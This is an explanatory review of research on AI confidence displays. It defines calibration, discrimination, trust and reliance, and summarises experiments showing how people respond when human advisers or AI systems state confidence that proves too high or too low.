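# How people react when an AI's displayed confidence proves too high or too low

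## What displayed confidence claims, and what it means for it to be wrong

Many AI systems show an estimate of how likely their answer is to be right. For example, an image classifier may print a percentage beside a diagnosis, or a chatbot may write that it is fairly sure. People use these estimates to decide whether to accept, check or ignore an answer, but the estimates are often too high or too low. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on what people do when they find this out. The results are hard to interpret without some definitions, because words such as "overconfident" and "trust" have several meanings.

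An AI's displayed confidence is the probability of being right that it shows with an answer, as a number or in words. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a figure of 80% only makes sense as a claim that eight in ten of all the answers shown with it are right. If an assistant shows "80%" next to each of ten answers and six are right, its displayed confidence was 20 percentage points too high on those ten questions.

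Confidence expressed in words works the same way but is less exact. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses three grades of wording, "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". It distinguishes these phrases from the probability that a language model computes internally. Chatbots do not usually show this probability, and it can influence users directly only if they see it.

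### Calibration

Calibration is how closely displayed confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual formal definition of perfect calibration, under which answers shown at confidence p are right with probability p, for every value of p. A display is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than the share of right answers, and underconfident when it is lower. Either error can occur at one level of confidence or on average over all answers.

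If an AI gets only six of ten answers right after displaying 80% confidence in each, a user has reason to suspect that its confidence is too high, but too little evidence to conclude that it is. An AI whose 80% answers are right 80% of the time will get six or fewer right in about 12% of sets of ten. With a hundred answers, it would get sixty or fewer right less than once in 100,000 sets.

Researchers usually sum up miscalibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by displayed confidence, take the gap between average confidence and share right in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

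$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\,acc_m - conf_m\,\right|$$

Here n is the number of answers, n_m the number in bin m, acc_m the share of those that are right, and conf_m their average displayed confidence. Suppose the assistant goes on to answer a hundred questions and uses three levels of confidence:

| Displayed confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap (shown minus right) | Weight × size of gap |
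|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 50% | −10 points | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% | +20 points | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 |
| 90% | 30 | 24 | 80% | +10 points | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| All (average 75%) | 100 | 64 | 64% | +11 points | ECE = 0.15 |

The assistant is underconfident at 40% and overconfident at 80% and 90%. The ECE of 0.15 does not show this because the formula drops the sign of each gap, and Steyvers and colleagues warn that a nonzero ECE can mix both errors. The average gap of 11 points keeps the sign but lets opposite errors cancel. The ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins and, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out, one badly wrong prediction may barely change it. With a thousand answers, turning one from right to wrong changes the ECE by at most 0.001, though a user who acted on that answer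 may remember the error.

Both kinds of bias occur in real systems. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of their day were overconfident, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found later families of networks that were both accurate and well calibrated.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A calibrated display can still give users no help in picking out wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of an AI that shows 60% confidence on every answer and is right 60% of the time. This AI is perfectly calibrated but lacks discrimination, which is how well displayed confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. By contrast, an AI that shows 95% on every right answer and 85% on every wrong one is badly overconfident, but a user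 who noticed the pattern could catch every error.

The common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means every right answer carries higher confidence than every wrong one. The assistant in the table has an AUC of about 0.63.

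Experience can teach a user to correct for a display's confidence levels, but it can't make the display better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Someone who learned to read the assistant's 40% as 50%, its 80% as 60% and its 90% as 80% would bring the ECE down to zero. The AUC would stay at 0.63, because the answers would still be ranked in the same order.

Yona and colleagues review studies of models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, in which the AUC on factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulate a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. Withholding enough doubtful answers to cut its errors to 5% also withholds 52% of its correct answers.

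### Bias on the log-odds scale

Percentages are an awkward scale for describing a constant bias, because adding 20 points turns 60% into 80% but 90% into an impossible 110%. Researchers therefore often use log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale 50% is 0, 80% is about 1.4 and 90% is about 2.2. No shift can push a probability past 0 or 100%. Adding 1 takes 60% to about 80%, 90% to 96% and 99% to 99.6%.

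In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) add 1 to the log odds of the AI's confidence to make the display overconfident and subtract 1 to make it underconfident. This shift changes the confidence levels but not their order, so apart from rounding on the screen, it does not affect discrimination.

### One confident error

A single wrong answer shown with high confidence does not prove that the displayed confidence is miscalibrated, though people notice such errors most and can easily take them as proof. A calibrated AI is wrong, on average, on one in ten of the answers it shows with 90% confidence. If it were never wrong on them, it would be underconfident. Over ten such answers, the chance of at least one error is 65%.

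A single error is some evidence that an AI's displayed confidence is too high. Suppose a user is unsure whether answers shown at 90% are right 90% of the time or only 70% of the time. An error is three times as likely in the second case, so seeing one should triple the odds that the display is overconfident. Each right answer multiplies those odds by 7/9. After nine right answers and one error, the record favours the calibrated AI by about three to one. After seven right and three wrong, it favours the overconfident one by between four and five to one. A user who reacts mainly to the error itself, rather than to the full count of right and wrong answers, will wrongly judge many calibrated displays to be overconfident.

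Researchers do not always use "miscalibrated" this strictly. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) applies the word to individual answers that are confidently incorrect (wrong, with high confidence) or unconfidently correct (right, with low confidence). Those two names are useful, but on the definition above only a group of answers can be miscalibrated.

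Labels for whole displays can also be imprecise. The answers that Dhuliawala and colleagues call calibrated are underconfident. Under the rule that generates them, 70% are right, but their average confidence is roughly 57%. In Li and Steyvers's "standard" display, confidence matches accuracy on average, with half the answers right and an average confidence of 50%, but not level by level. By a similar calculation, answers shown at 60% confidence are right about 96% of the time. So when an experiment's description calls a display "calibrated", it may mean only that the display was less biased than another.

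### Trust and reliance

Trust is the user's belief that the AI is reliable. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, quote a widely used 2004 definition by John Lee and Katrina See, which describes trust as an attitude of expecting an agent to help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, whether accepting it, rejecting it or moving towards it.

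Ratings are the simplest measure of trust. Participants say how much they agree with a sentence such as "I trust the agent", or fill in a longer questionnaire; *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a validated twelve-item scale and a three-item short form. Bets are another measure. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' game, a participant judges whether the AI's answer is right or wrong, then stakes between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement. The stake is a slightly odd measure of trust, since a participant who is certain the AI is wrong can also bet the full 10 cents. It comes closer to measuring how well people think they can tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and it will also vary with their appetite for risk.

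To measure reliance on yes-or-no questions, experimenters often ask the participant for a decision, show the AI's answer, and let the participant decide again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switches to the AI's answer. The measure excludes initial agreements because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance from a decision that already matched the advice.

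When the answer is a quantity, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the movement towards the advice divided by the initial distance from it:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

In an example from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, a participant guesses that a flight covers 400 km, receives the advice 500 km and settles on 450 km. The participant has moved 50 km of the 100 km toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 50/100, or 0.5. Ignoring the advice scores 0 and adopting it fully scores 1.

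The ratio is unreliable when the first guess is close to the advice, because a small change of mind then produces a very large weight. For this reason, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes cases where the gap is less than five units and limits the remaining values to the range from 0 to 1. Averages can also be ambiguous. A mean of 0.3 could come from people who always move 30% of the way to the advice or, as Love and colleagues explain, from people who ignore the advice seven times in ten and copy it the other three.

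Trust and reliance often move together, but not always. Imagine a clerk who codes invoices with an AI's help. She catches three mistakes that the AI presented confidently, and her trust rating drops from 6 to 3 out of 7. But coding an invoice by hand takes her ten minutes and two hundred are waiting, so she keeps accepting the suggestions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list saving time and reducing workload among the factors other than trust that drive reliance. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were also openly sceptical of AI answers but relied on them heavily.

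A person can also trust an AI without relying on it. Once the clerk has learned to do the work correctly 97% of the time, she may stop using an AI that she still believes is right 90% of the time. She may also reject a suggestion because she trusts the 30% confidence shown beside it.

### Bad reliance, feedback and the questions

Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. A biased display can cause either. Someone who gets 70% of the questions right alone gains from the AI's answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right. The assistant in the opening case shows 80% on answers that are right 60% of the time, so a user who takes the figure at face value replaces her own answers with ones that are less likely to be right. An underconfident display that shows 60% on answers that are right 80% of the time leads the same user to overrule an AI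 she should have followed.

The measured rate of overreliance depends on how overreliance is defined. Suppose an AI gives the wrong answer to twenty yes-or-no questions. A participant initially gives the same wrong answer to twelve of them and keeps it. She initially answers the other eight correctly, but switches to the AI's answer on two after seeing its advice. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, every final agreement with wrong advice is overreliance, so the rate is fourteen in twenty, or 70%. Under the stricter view, only the right answers she gave up are evidence that the advice affected her, so the rate is two in eight, or 25%.

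Users can discover that an AI's displayed confidence is biased only if they eventually learn whether its answers were right. Showing them this after a decision is called outcome feedback. Because they see one outcome at a time, users have to remember how often the AI was right at each level of confidence. Feedback in ordinary use is also uneven, because people tend to find out when they act on a wrong answer but may never find out when they reject a right one. Experiments can remove this imbalance by revealing the outcome after every decision.

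Experiments that give users feedback test whether they notice that displayed confidence is wrong, how far their trust and reliance fall after they see the errors, and how quickly each recovers. They also compare the harm done by overconfident and underconfident displays, and test whether users can learn to correct for the error, such as by reading "90%" as 70%, which is called mental recalibration. Much of this work starts from a hypothesis about human advisers, the presumption of calibration, which holds that people assume stated confidence is accurate until evidence contradicts it. If that is right, a designer could improve decisions for a while with a strategic display, one deliberately moved away from the calibrated value. The open question is what happens to that benefit as users see more evidence.

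## Why people believe stated confidence until it is disproved: evidence from human advisers

Someone who sees "90%" beside an AI's first answer must decide how much to believe that figure without a track record to check it against. Psychologists have studied the same problem with human witnesses and advisers. They agree that people at first favour the confident speaker, but disagree about what happens when that speaker turns out to be wrong.

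### Two accounts of why confidence persuades

In 2004, Price and Stone introduced the term "confidence heuristic" for a mental shortcut in which people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, and keep doing so even when past results suggest they shouldn't. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun proposed the presumption of calibration in 2008. Under this hypothesis, people also believe the more confident speaker at first, but only until they can compare a speaker's confidence with the results.

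*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) points out that the two accounts therefore make the same prediction as long as nobody knows who was right. Both also predict that when a confident speaker and a hesitant one both prove right, the confident one will be more credible. If both make the same error, the confidence heuristic predicts that the confident speaker will remain more credible, while the presumption of calibration predicts that the hesitant speaker will become more credible.

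Price and Stone's experiment supported the confidence heuristic. Sah and colleagues report that participants saw two advisers forecast whether stocks would rise or fall. The advisers always picked the same direction and were right in 18 of 24 cases, but one stated probabilities 15 percentage points higher than the other's. Participants saw the outcomes and still preferred the more confident adviser.

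This is weaker evidence for the heuristic than it looks. Suppose one adviser says 75% every time, the other says 90%, and both are right in 18 of 24 cases (75%). The 90% adviser is overconfident, and his average squared error is slightly worse (0.21 against 0.19). But his forecast was closer to the outcome in all 18 cases where the forecast came true. A participant who compared the advisers case by case would judge him better in 18 cases and worse in 6, and might prefer him because of his record rather than in spite of it.

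Sah and colleagues raise this possibility and two others. The participants made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they may have paid little attention to the results. The 15-point difference may also have been too small to notice. Few people keep a careful tally, though one could have exposed the difference, since an adviser who really was right 90% of the time would get 18 or fewer out of 24 right in only about 3% of runs.

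### Witnesses who make a mistake

The main evidence for the presumption of calibration comes from fictional court cases. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) ran two experiments with college students. An error in testimony damaged witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about the mistaken detail than when they had been unsure of it.

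In the second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the less confident witness more credible, according to the British Psychological Society's summary.

In this reversal, participants seem to have used each witness's mistake to judge how far to trust that witness's confidence, and then applied that judgment to the testimony about the accident, even though the mistake had nothing to do with the accident. A pure confidence heuristic can't explain the reversal, because the confident witness sounded just as confident throughout. Accuracy alone can't explain it either, because both witnesses had made the same kind of mistake.

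*The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) reports two more experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident. Again, neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. The paper adds that credibility depends on whether speakers had good reason to believe what they said.

These experiments use "calibration" in a looser sense than the one defined earlier. They call a witness well calibrated if she is confident when right and unconfident when wrong, which is closer to discrimination. If a witness is sure of three true statements and unsure of a fourth that proves false, jurors can tell from her doubt which statement to discount. It is sensible to prefer her to a witness who is sure of all four, but jurors can do so without comparing a level of confidence with a rate of right answers. A user has to make that comparison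 to notice that the answers an AI gives with 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time.

### Advisers who guess people's weights

Sah and colleagues came closer to that comparison by giving each participant one adviser, whose confidence stayed steady over a series of results. In their first study, 184 people, most of them students, estimated the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. They assigned probabilities to 14 ten-pound bands between 90 and 230 lb, received their adviser's opinion, and could then revise their answers. More accurate answers earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. The researchers told participants that the advisers had seen full-body pictures, which gave participants good reason to listen.

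Each participant had one of four fictional advisers. The adviser was either confident (95% on average) or unconfident (30% on average), and either right or wrong on all of the first five photographs. A wrong adviser missed by two to four bands. On those five photographs, the participant saw the adviser's confidence and then the true weight. On the last five, the adviser always named the correct band but gave no confidence, and the participant received no feedback. Participants then rated their adviser on six statements, such as "I trusted my advisor", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a credibility score.

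Accuracy had by far the largest effect on credibility. Accurate advisers scored 3.84 on average and inaccurate ones 2.53 (F(1,180) = 142.03, p < .001; a small p means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). Confidence had no reliable effect overall, with 3.11 for confident advisers and 3.26 for unconfident ones (p = .19), because it helped accurate advisers and hurt inaccurate ones:

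- Among advisers who had been right, participants rated the confident one 4.00 and the unconfident one 3.67 (F(1,180) = 5.09, p = .026).
- Among advisers who had been wrong, they rated the confident one 2.23 and the unconfident one 2.84 (F(1,180) = 14.29, p < .001).

The effect of confidence depended on accuracy, F(1,180) = 18.54, p < .001. The presumption of calibration predicts this result, but the confidence heuristic does not.

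The mismatches in this study were very large. An adviser who was right 95% of the time would get five answers in a row wrong about once in three million sets of five, and one who was right 30% of the time would get five in a row right about once in 400. Participants therefore had overwhelming evidence of overconfidence and strong evidence of underconfidence. The overconfident adviser was also further off (by 95 points, against 70 for the underconfident one), so the two penalties are hard to compare directly.

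Unlike trust, reliance varied reliably only with the adviser's accuracy. The weight of advice averaged 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones (F(1,180) = 32.53, p < .001). Confidence made no reliable difference (0.67 against 0.71, p = .40), and neither did its match with accuracy (p = .21). The results were the same for the first five photographs alone, where the adviser's confidence was on the screen. When advisers had been wrong, people thought less of the confident one than of the unconfident one, but they didn't reliably follow the confident one's advice less.

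Sah and colleagues suggest that the weight of advice may be a noisier measure than the ratings, or that it may reflect influences people are not aware of. A more ordinary explanation is that participants who could see only a head and shoulders may have had little choice but to rely on an adviser who had seen the whole body, whatever they thought of him.

### When feedback is missing or costs something

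The second study tested what happens when people can't easily find out whether the adviser was right. It had 377 participants, again mostly students, and used five photographs and the same four kinds of adviser. One group learned after each photograph how far off the adviser had been. Another group never learned this. A third could buy the information in advance for one lottery ticket, half the most that anyone could earn on a photograph.

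| Feedback | Credibility: confident / unconfident adviser | Weight of advice: confident / unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 / 3.62 (p = .10) | 0.72 / 0.63 (p = .20) |
| None | 3.54 / 3.20 (p = .006) | 0.93 / 0.60 (p = .003) |
| For sale | no reliable difference (p = .24) | 0.77 / 0.54 (p = .011) |

When feedback was free, participants again penalised overconfidence. They rated advisers who were always wrong 2.39 if confident and 2.98 if unconfident (F(1,116) = 10.15, p = .002). This time they did not penalise underconfidence, rating accurate advisers 4.41 if confident and 4.27 if unconfident (p = .44). Reliance again depended on accuracy (0.82 against 0.53, F(1,116) = 14.21, p < .001).

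Without feedback, confident advisers earned higher ratings and moved people's estimates much further, whether or not the advice was right. Judging roughly from the figures, people discounted a confident stranger very little. If a participant took "95% confident" at face value, she would put 95% of her probability on the adviser's band and leave the other 5% spread as before, which would move her average estimate 95% of the way to the advice. The actual figure was 93%. By the same logic, an adviser who was 30% confident should have moved people 30% of the way, but he moved them 60%, perhaps because they reasoned that even if he had the wrong band, the right one was probably close by.

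Participants were more cautious in rating the adviser than in using his advice. They rated a confident, accurate adviser 3.54 when they didn't know he was accurate and 4.41 when they did (F(1,62) = 37.36, p < .001), but the weight they gave his advice hardly differed (0.89 and 0.84, p = .73). Sah and colleagues conclude that people only tentatively presume that advisers are calibrated. That seems right for participants' opinions of the adviser, but they adjusted their estimates almost as if they had no doubts.

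When feedback was for sale, about 44% of participants bought it at least once, and they took up 22% of the offers. They bought it less often when advisers were confident (0.63 times on average, against 1.58 for unconfident advisers; F(1,122) = 11.47, p = .001), although confident advisers were just as likely to be wrong. People who never bought feedback followed confident advisers much more than unconfident ones (0.83 against 0.42), while people who bought it followed both equally (0.67 and 0.68). Participants chose whether to buy, so buyers may already have differed from the others. But the researchers assigned the advisers at random, so the drop in buying is an effect of the adviser's confidence, and it can delay the discovery that an adviser is overconfident.

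### Claims that people can check and manners that they can't

People do not always penalize overconfidence, even when they are given evidence of it. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) describes three studies by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) in which people who acted confident in groups gained status. They kept it after the rest of the group saw clear, objective evidence of how they had performed, and ended up with no less status than people who had judged themselves accurately.

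Tenney and colleagues thought the difference came from how people had expressed their confidence. The fictional witnesses had stated it, whereas Kennedy's confident group members had shown it mainly through posture and tone of voice. Someone who speaks loudly hasn't claimed anything specific that a bad result could clearly refute.

To test this, they asked 444 people online to choose a partner for a task that involved guessing emotions from photographs of faces. The partners' scores would count towards a $50 prize draw. Both candidates had already done a practice round. Half the participants read what each candidate thought of his own performance. One was confident that he had beaten the vast majority, and the other thought that he had probably scored below average. The other half watched short videos in which the candidates only gave some personal background, one sprawling and speaking firmly,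 the other hunched and quiet. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Participants rated how much they wanted each partner on a scale from 1 to 6, before and after the news:

| How candidates showed confidence | Confident candidate | Cautious candidate | Share choosing the confident one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written claims | 4.39 → 2.80 | 3.19 → 3.19 | 68% → 40% |
| Manner on video | 4.12 → 2.82 | 3.07 → 2.45 | 69% → 67% |

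The written claims produced the same reversal as the witness experiments, but the confident manner did not. Tenney and colleagues found the same difference in three further versions of the study, one with a different task, one with women as the candidates, and one in a laboratory where students met the candidates in person.

The man with the confident manner still lost 1.30 points in his rating, compared with 1.59 for the man with the confident claim. The difference between the two falls was borderline significant (p = .054), and in the version with women it was negligible. The cautious candidates differed more. The one who had said that he did badly lost nothing when this proved true, while the one who had only looked timid lost 0.62 points. So part of the reversal came from people giving credit for an explicit and accurate admission of doubt.

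People could also reward excessive doubt. In the laboratory version, participants learned that both candidates' scores were average. The candidate who had placed himself below average had therefore been underconfident, and his rating rose from 3.81 to 4.13. In this version, ratings fell clearly more after a confident claim (0.89 points) than after a confident manner (0.41 points; F(1,254) = 17.68, p < .001).

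Another experiment, with 536 participants, varied what the candidates' behaviour seemed to refer to. Everyone watched the same videos of two men tapping at a tablet, one briskly and nodding, the other slowly and hesitantly. Half the participants believed that the men were doing the emotion task, and half that they were rating products online. Everyone then learned that both men had done badly on the emotion task. Participants who thought they had watched the emotion task no longer preferred the confident man (2.84 against 3.00 for the cautious one, p = .114), while those who thought they had watched product ratings still did (3.23 against 2.82, p < .001). Because the videos were identical, the difference must come from whether participants connected the confidence to the task on which the men did badly. That connection removed the confident man's advantage but did not reliably reverse it,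 whereas a written claim had.

Tenney and colleagues also made the comparison with advisers, which is closer to an AI user's situation. A confident adviser and a cautious one had each made one good business decision and one bad one, and 302 students chose which adviser was more likely to be right about another decision. When the confident adviser had both sounded sure and stated his confidence, 68% chose the cautious adviser. When he had only sounded sure, 62% did. Among students who had watched the advisers with the sound off, and so could not clearly link the confidence to either decision, only 43% did.

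### Errors with an excuse

Speakers who make an explicit, confident and mistaken claim can escape most of the penalty if they had good reason to make it. In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) adapted the car-accident case from the second 2008 experiment. Two witnesses disagreed about which driver was at fault but identified the same man as a passenger. Both were confident about the accident and the weather, but only one was confident about the passenger.

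In one experiment, 108 participants first learned that the identification was wrong, and then that the passenger had an identical twin who was a friend of the driver. In the other, 109 participants first learned that the identification was right, and then that security footage showed the passenger with his back to the witnesses the whole time. The table gives credibility ratings from 1 to 6 and the share of participants who believed the confident witness over the other witness.

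| What participants knew | Confident witness | Unconfident witness | Believed the confident one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Identification wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| Wrong, but there was a twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| *Separate group:* testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Identification right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Right, but could not see the face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

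The twin restored most of the confident witness's credibility, though his rating stayed slightly but significantly below its starting level. In the 2008 experiment, which had 105 participants, his credibility recovered completely. The footage lowered a confident witness's credibility even though he had been right.

Both reactions make sense if people are trying to judge how far to believe the witness in future. A calibrated speaker will sometimes be confidently wrong, and the twin is a reason to think this was one of those times. A lucky guess is little evidence that the next guess will be right. So people don't simply count errors, at least when someone explains why an error happened. When nobody did, a single mistake took the confident witness from being much more credible than the other witness to being much less credible.

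The unconfident witness's rating did not fall when an identification he had doubted proved correct. It was 4.03 before the news and 4.10 after. Sah and colleagues found a small penalty for underconfidence in one study and none in the other, so there is little evidence that people penalize human advisers for it.

Another explanation of the penalty is that confidence is a commitment. Vullioud and colleagues (2017), whose argument Pozzi and Mazzarella build on, hold that a confident speaker invites others to rely on him and puts his reputation at stake, which gives him a motive to be right. On this view, an overconfident speaker has done something close to breaking a promise, and others punish him for it. Vullioud and colleagues found that when speakers were wrong, people penalized those who had been confident more than those they had trusted for other reasons, such as past accuracy. That fits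 the broken-promise explanation, but it may not rule out the simpler one that people are only revising their estimate of how reliable the speaker is, because a good record is also a reason to forgive one error.

### From people to machines

In these experiments, overconfident speakers lost credibility when they had made a claim that people could check, people learned the result clearly and at no cost, and the speakers had no good excuse for the error. A percentage beside an AI's answer is about as explicit as a claim can be. If people treat machines like human advisers, they should believe the number at first and trust the AI less after feedback shows that the number was too high.

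A percentage does leave some room for error, though. The overconfident adviser in the weight-guessing task said 95% and was never right. An AI that shows 80% on answers that are right 60% of the time overstates its accuracy by 20 points, which is close to the 15-point exaggeration that didn't put off Price and Stone's participants. These experiments show that people react to gross overconfidence, but they provide much less evidence about whether people would detect a milder kind. Overconfidence may be even harder to detect in a chatbot that writes in an assured tone and gives no number, if its tone works like a confident posture, but none of these experiments tested that.

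Ordinary use of AI also seems closer to the condition in which Sah and colleagues charged participants for feedback than to the one in which they gave it for free. Checking an AI's answer takes time. If users check confident answers least, as participants did with confident advisers, they will miss many of the errors that would reveal the AI's overconfidence.

Unlike a human adviser, an AI can't be embarrassed and has no personal reputation to protect. If people penalize confident errors partly to punish a broken commitment, they may penalize a machine less. But if they are only revising their estimate of the adviser's reliability, the penalty should be the same for a machine. Excuses may be less effective for an AI. Jurors understand why a witness would confuse identical twins, but a user who sees only an answer and a percentage can't tell an understandable mistake from a baffling one.

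The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. In most of them, people saw one or two results and then chose which of two speakers they preferred, while an AI user often sees hundreds of answers from a single system. The weight-guessing experiment ran for five rounds, but the adviser's confidence barely changed from one photograph to the next. An AI's confidence varies from answer to answer, so experiments with AI advisers have to establish whether users can detect a bias despite that variation.

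## Whether users notice that an AI's confidence is wrong

To find out whether an AI's displayed confidence is accurate, a user has to compare it with the share of answers that turn out to be right. If the confidence is only slightly too high or too low, this takes a lot of answers, even for someone who keeps perfect records.

### How many answers it takes

Suppose an AI shows 80% with every answer but is right only 70% of the time. In 20 answers, a user who believes the display expects 16 right ones, and on average she gets 14. If 80% were accurate, the number of right answers in 20 would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

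$$\sqrt{20 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 1.8$$

The shortfall of two answers is only about one standard deviation. A perfectly calibrated AI would get 14 or fewer right in about one in five sets of 20.

A reasonable test should wrongly accuse a calibrated AI no more than 5% of the time, and should catch this overconfident one 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of answers it needs is

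$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} + 0.842\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}}{0.8 - 0.7}\right)^2 \approx 109$$

The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real mismatch. A user who checked one answer a day would need more than three months to detect the mismatch. If the AI showed 60% confidence and was right 70% of the time, she would need about 142 answers, because results vary more by chance when the probability is closer to 50%.

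Users need far fewer answers to detect a larger gap between confidence and accuracy. If the AI shows 80% confidence and is right 60% of the time, about 29 answers are enough. If it shows 95% and is right only half the time, five are enough. The user can conclude that it is overconfident if two or more of the five are wrong. That would happen 81% of the time with this AI, but only 2% of the time with a calibrated one. Two wrong answers in a row at 95% confidence are strong evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated AI would give them only one time in 400.

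These figures assume that the user learns whether each answer was right and does the arithmetic correctly. If the AI's confidence varied, she would have to add up all the percentages and compare the total with the number of right answers. If she checked only 22% of the answers, the rate at which Sah and colleagues' participants bought feedback, she would need nearly 500 answers to collect 109 results.

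### When users never learn who was right

Two online experiments, each with 126 people, tested AI confidence that was, on average, ten points too low or too high. Participants looked at photographs and decided whether each one showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its confidence shown as a percentage and a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer. People got about 65% of the photographs right without help. The AI was right on 70% of them for every participant, but its average confidence was 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest. On any one photograph, its confidence could be up to 15 points above or below that average.

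Participants practised on ten photographs, answered questions about the AI, and then judged thirty more. In the first experiment, they never found out which answers were right. When the researchers asked whether the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 26% to 29% of those who saw a biased display chose correctly, compared with about 33% expected from guessing.

Better performance would have been surprising, because the participants' only evidence was how often the AI agreed with them. Someone who is right 65% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, should agree with a 70% accurate AI on about 51% of photographs and with an 80% accurate AI on about 56%, a difference of about half an agreement over ten photographs.

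The bias still affected their decisions on the next thirty photographs:

| Average confidence shown | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Overreliance: switched to a wrong answer | Underreliance: did not switch to a right answer | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
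| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

The overconfident display raised overreliance (p < .001) and the underconfident display raised underreliance (p < .001), compared with the display that matched the AI's accuracy. Each reduced the gain in accuracy by about five points (p = .018 and p = .005).

The high underreliance rates fit the other columns only if they include photographs on which the participant had already chosen the right city and had no need to switch, so they do not mean that people rejected three in four of the AI's right answers. The AI was right on 21 of the 30 photographs, and someone working alone would get about seven of those 21 wrong. Participants switched to the AI's right answer on 5.7 photographs with the matching display and 3.5 with the underconfident one. On this rough estimate, they rejected about a quarter of the AI's corrections with the matching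 display and half with the underconfident one.

Participants in the three groups rated their trust in the AI's answers about equally (5.0, 5.2 and 5.2 out of 7, p = .33). The confidence percentages changed how often people followed the AI but not how reliable they thought it was.

The researchers concluded that people find miscalibration hard to detect and assume that an AI's confidence is accurate. This fits the presumption of calibration, but participants never saw whether the AI was right, so the experiment did not test whether people learn from outcomes. Even if the researchers had shown the outcomes of the ten practice photographs, a careful participant could not have been sure of the bias, because a calibrated AI that shows 80% confidence gets seven or fewer right in 32% of sets of ten. Li and Steyvers gave participants feedback over 50 trials, which is a better test of learning.

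### Telling users about the bias

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants before the practice round whether their AI's confidence was biased. Those with the overconfident AI read that it was overconfident, with a definition of the word and an example of an AI that shows 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. Those with the underconfident AI read that it was "unconfident", with an example of an AI that shows 70% confidence but is right 90% of the time. The third group read that their AI was well calibrated. Everyone had to spend at least ten seconds on the page and tick a box to confirm they had understood it.

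During practice, participants also learned after each photograph whether their final answer was right. After the ten practice photographs, they saw how accurate they and the AI had been. They then judged the remaining thirty photographs without feedback.

About 75% of those with a biased display now identified the bias correctly. This is a large improvement, though the researchers had given them the answer only ten photographs earlier, and a quarter of them still got it wrong. It also did little for their decisions:

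| Average confidence shown | Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Overreliance | Underreliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 4.4 | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 5.0 | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 4.4 | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

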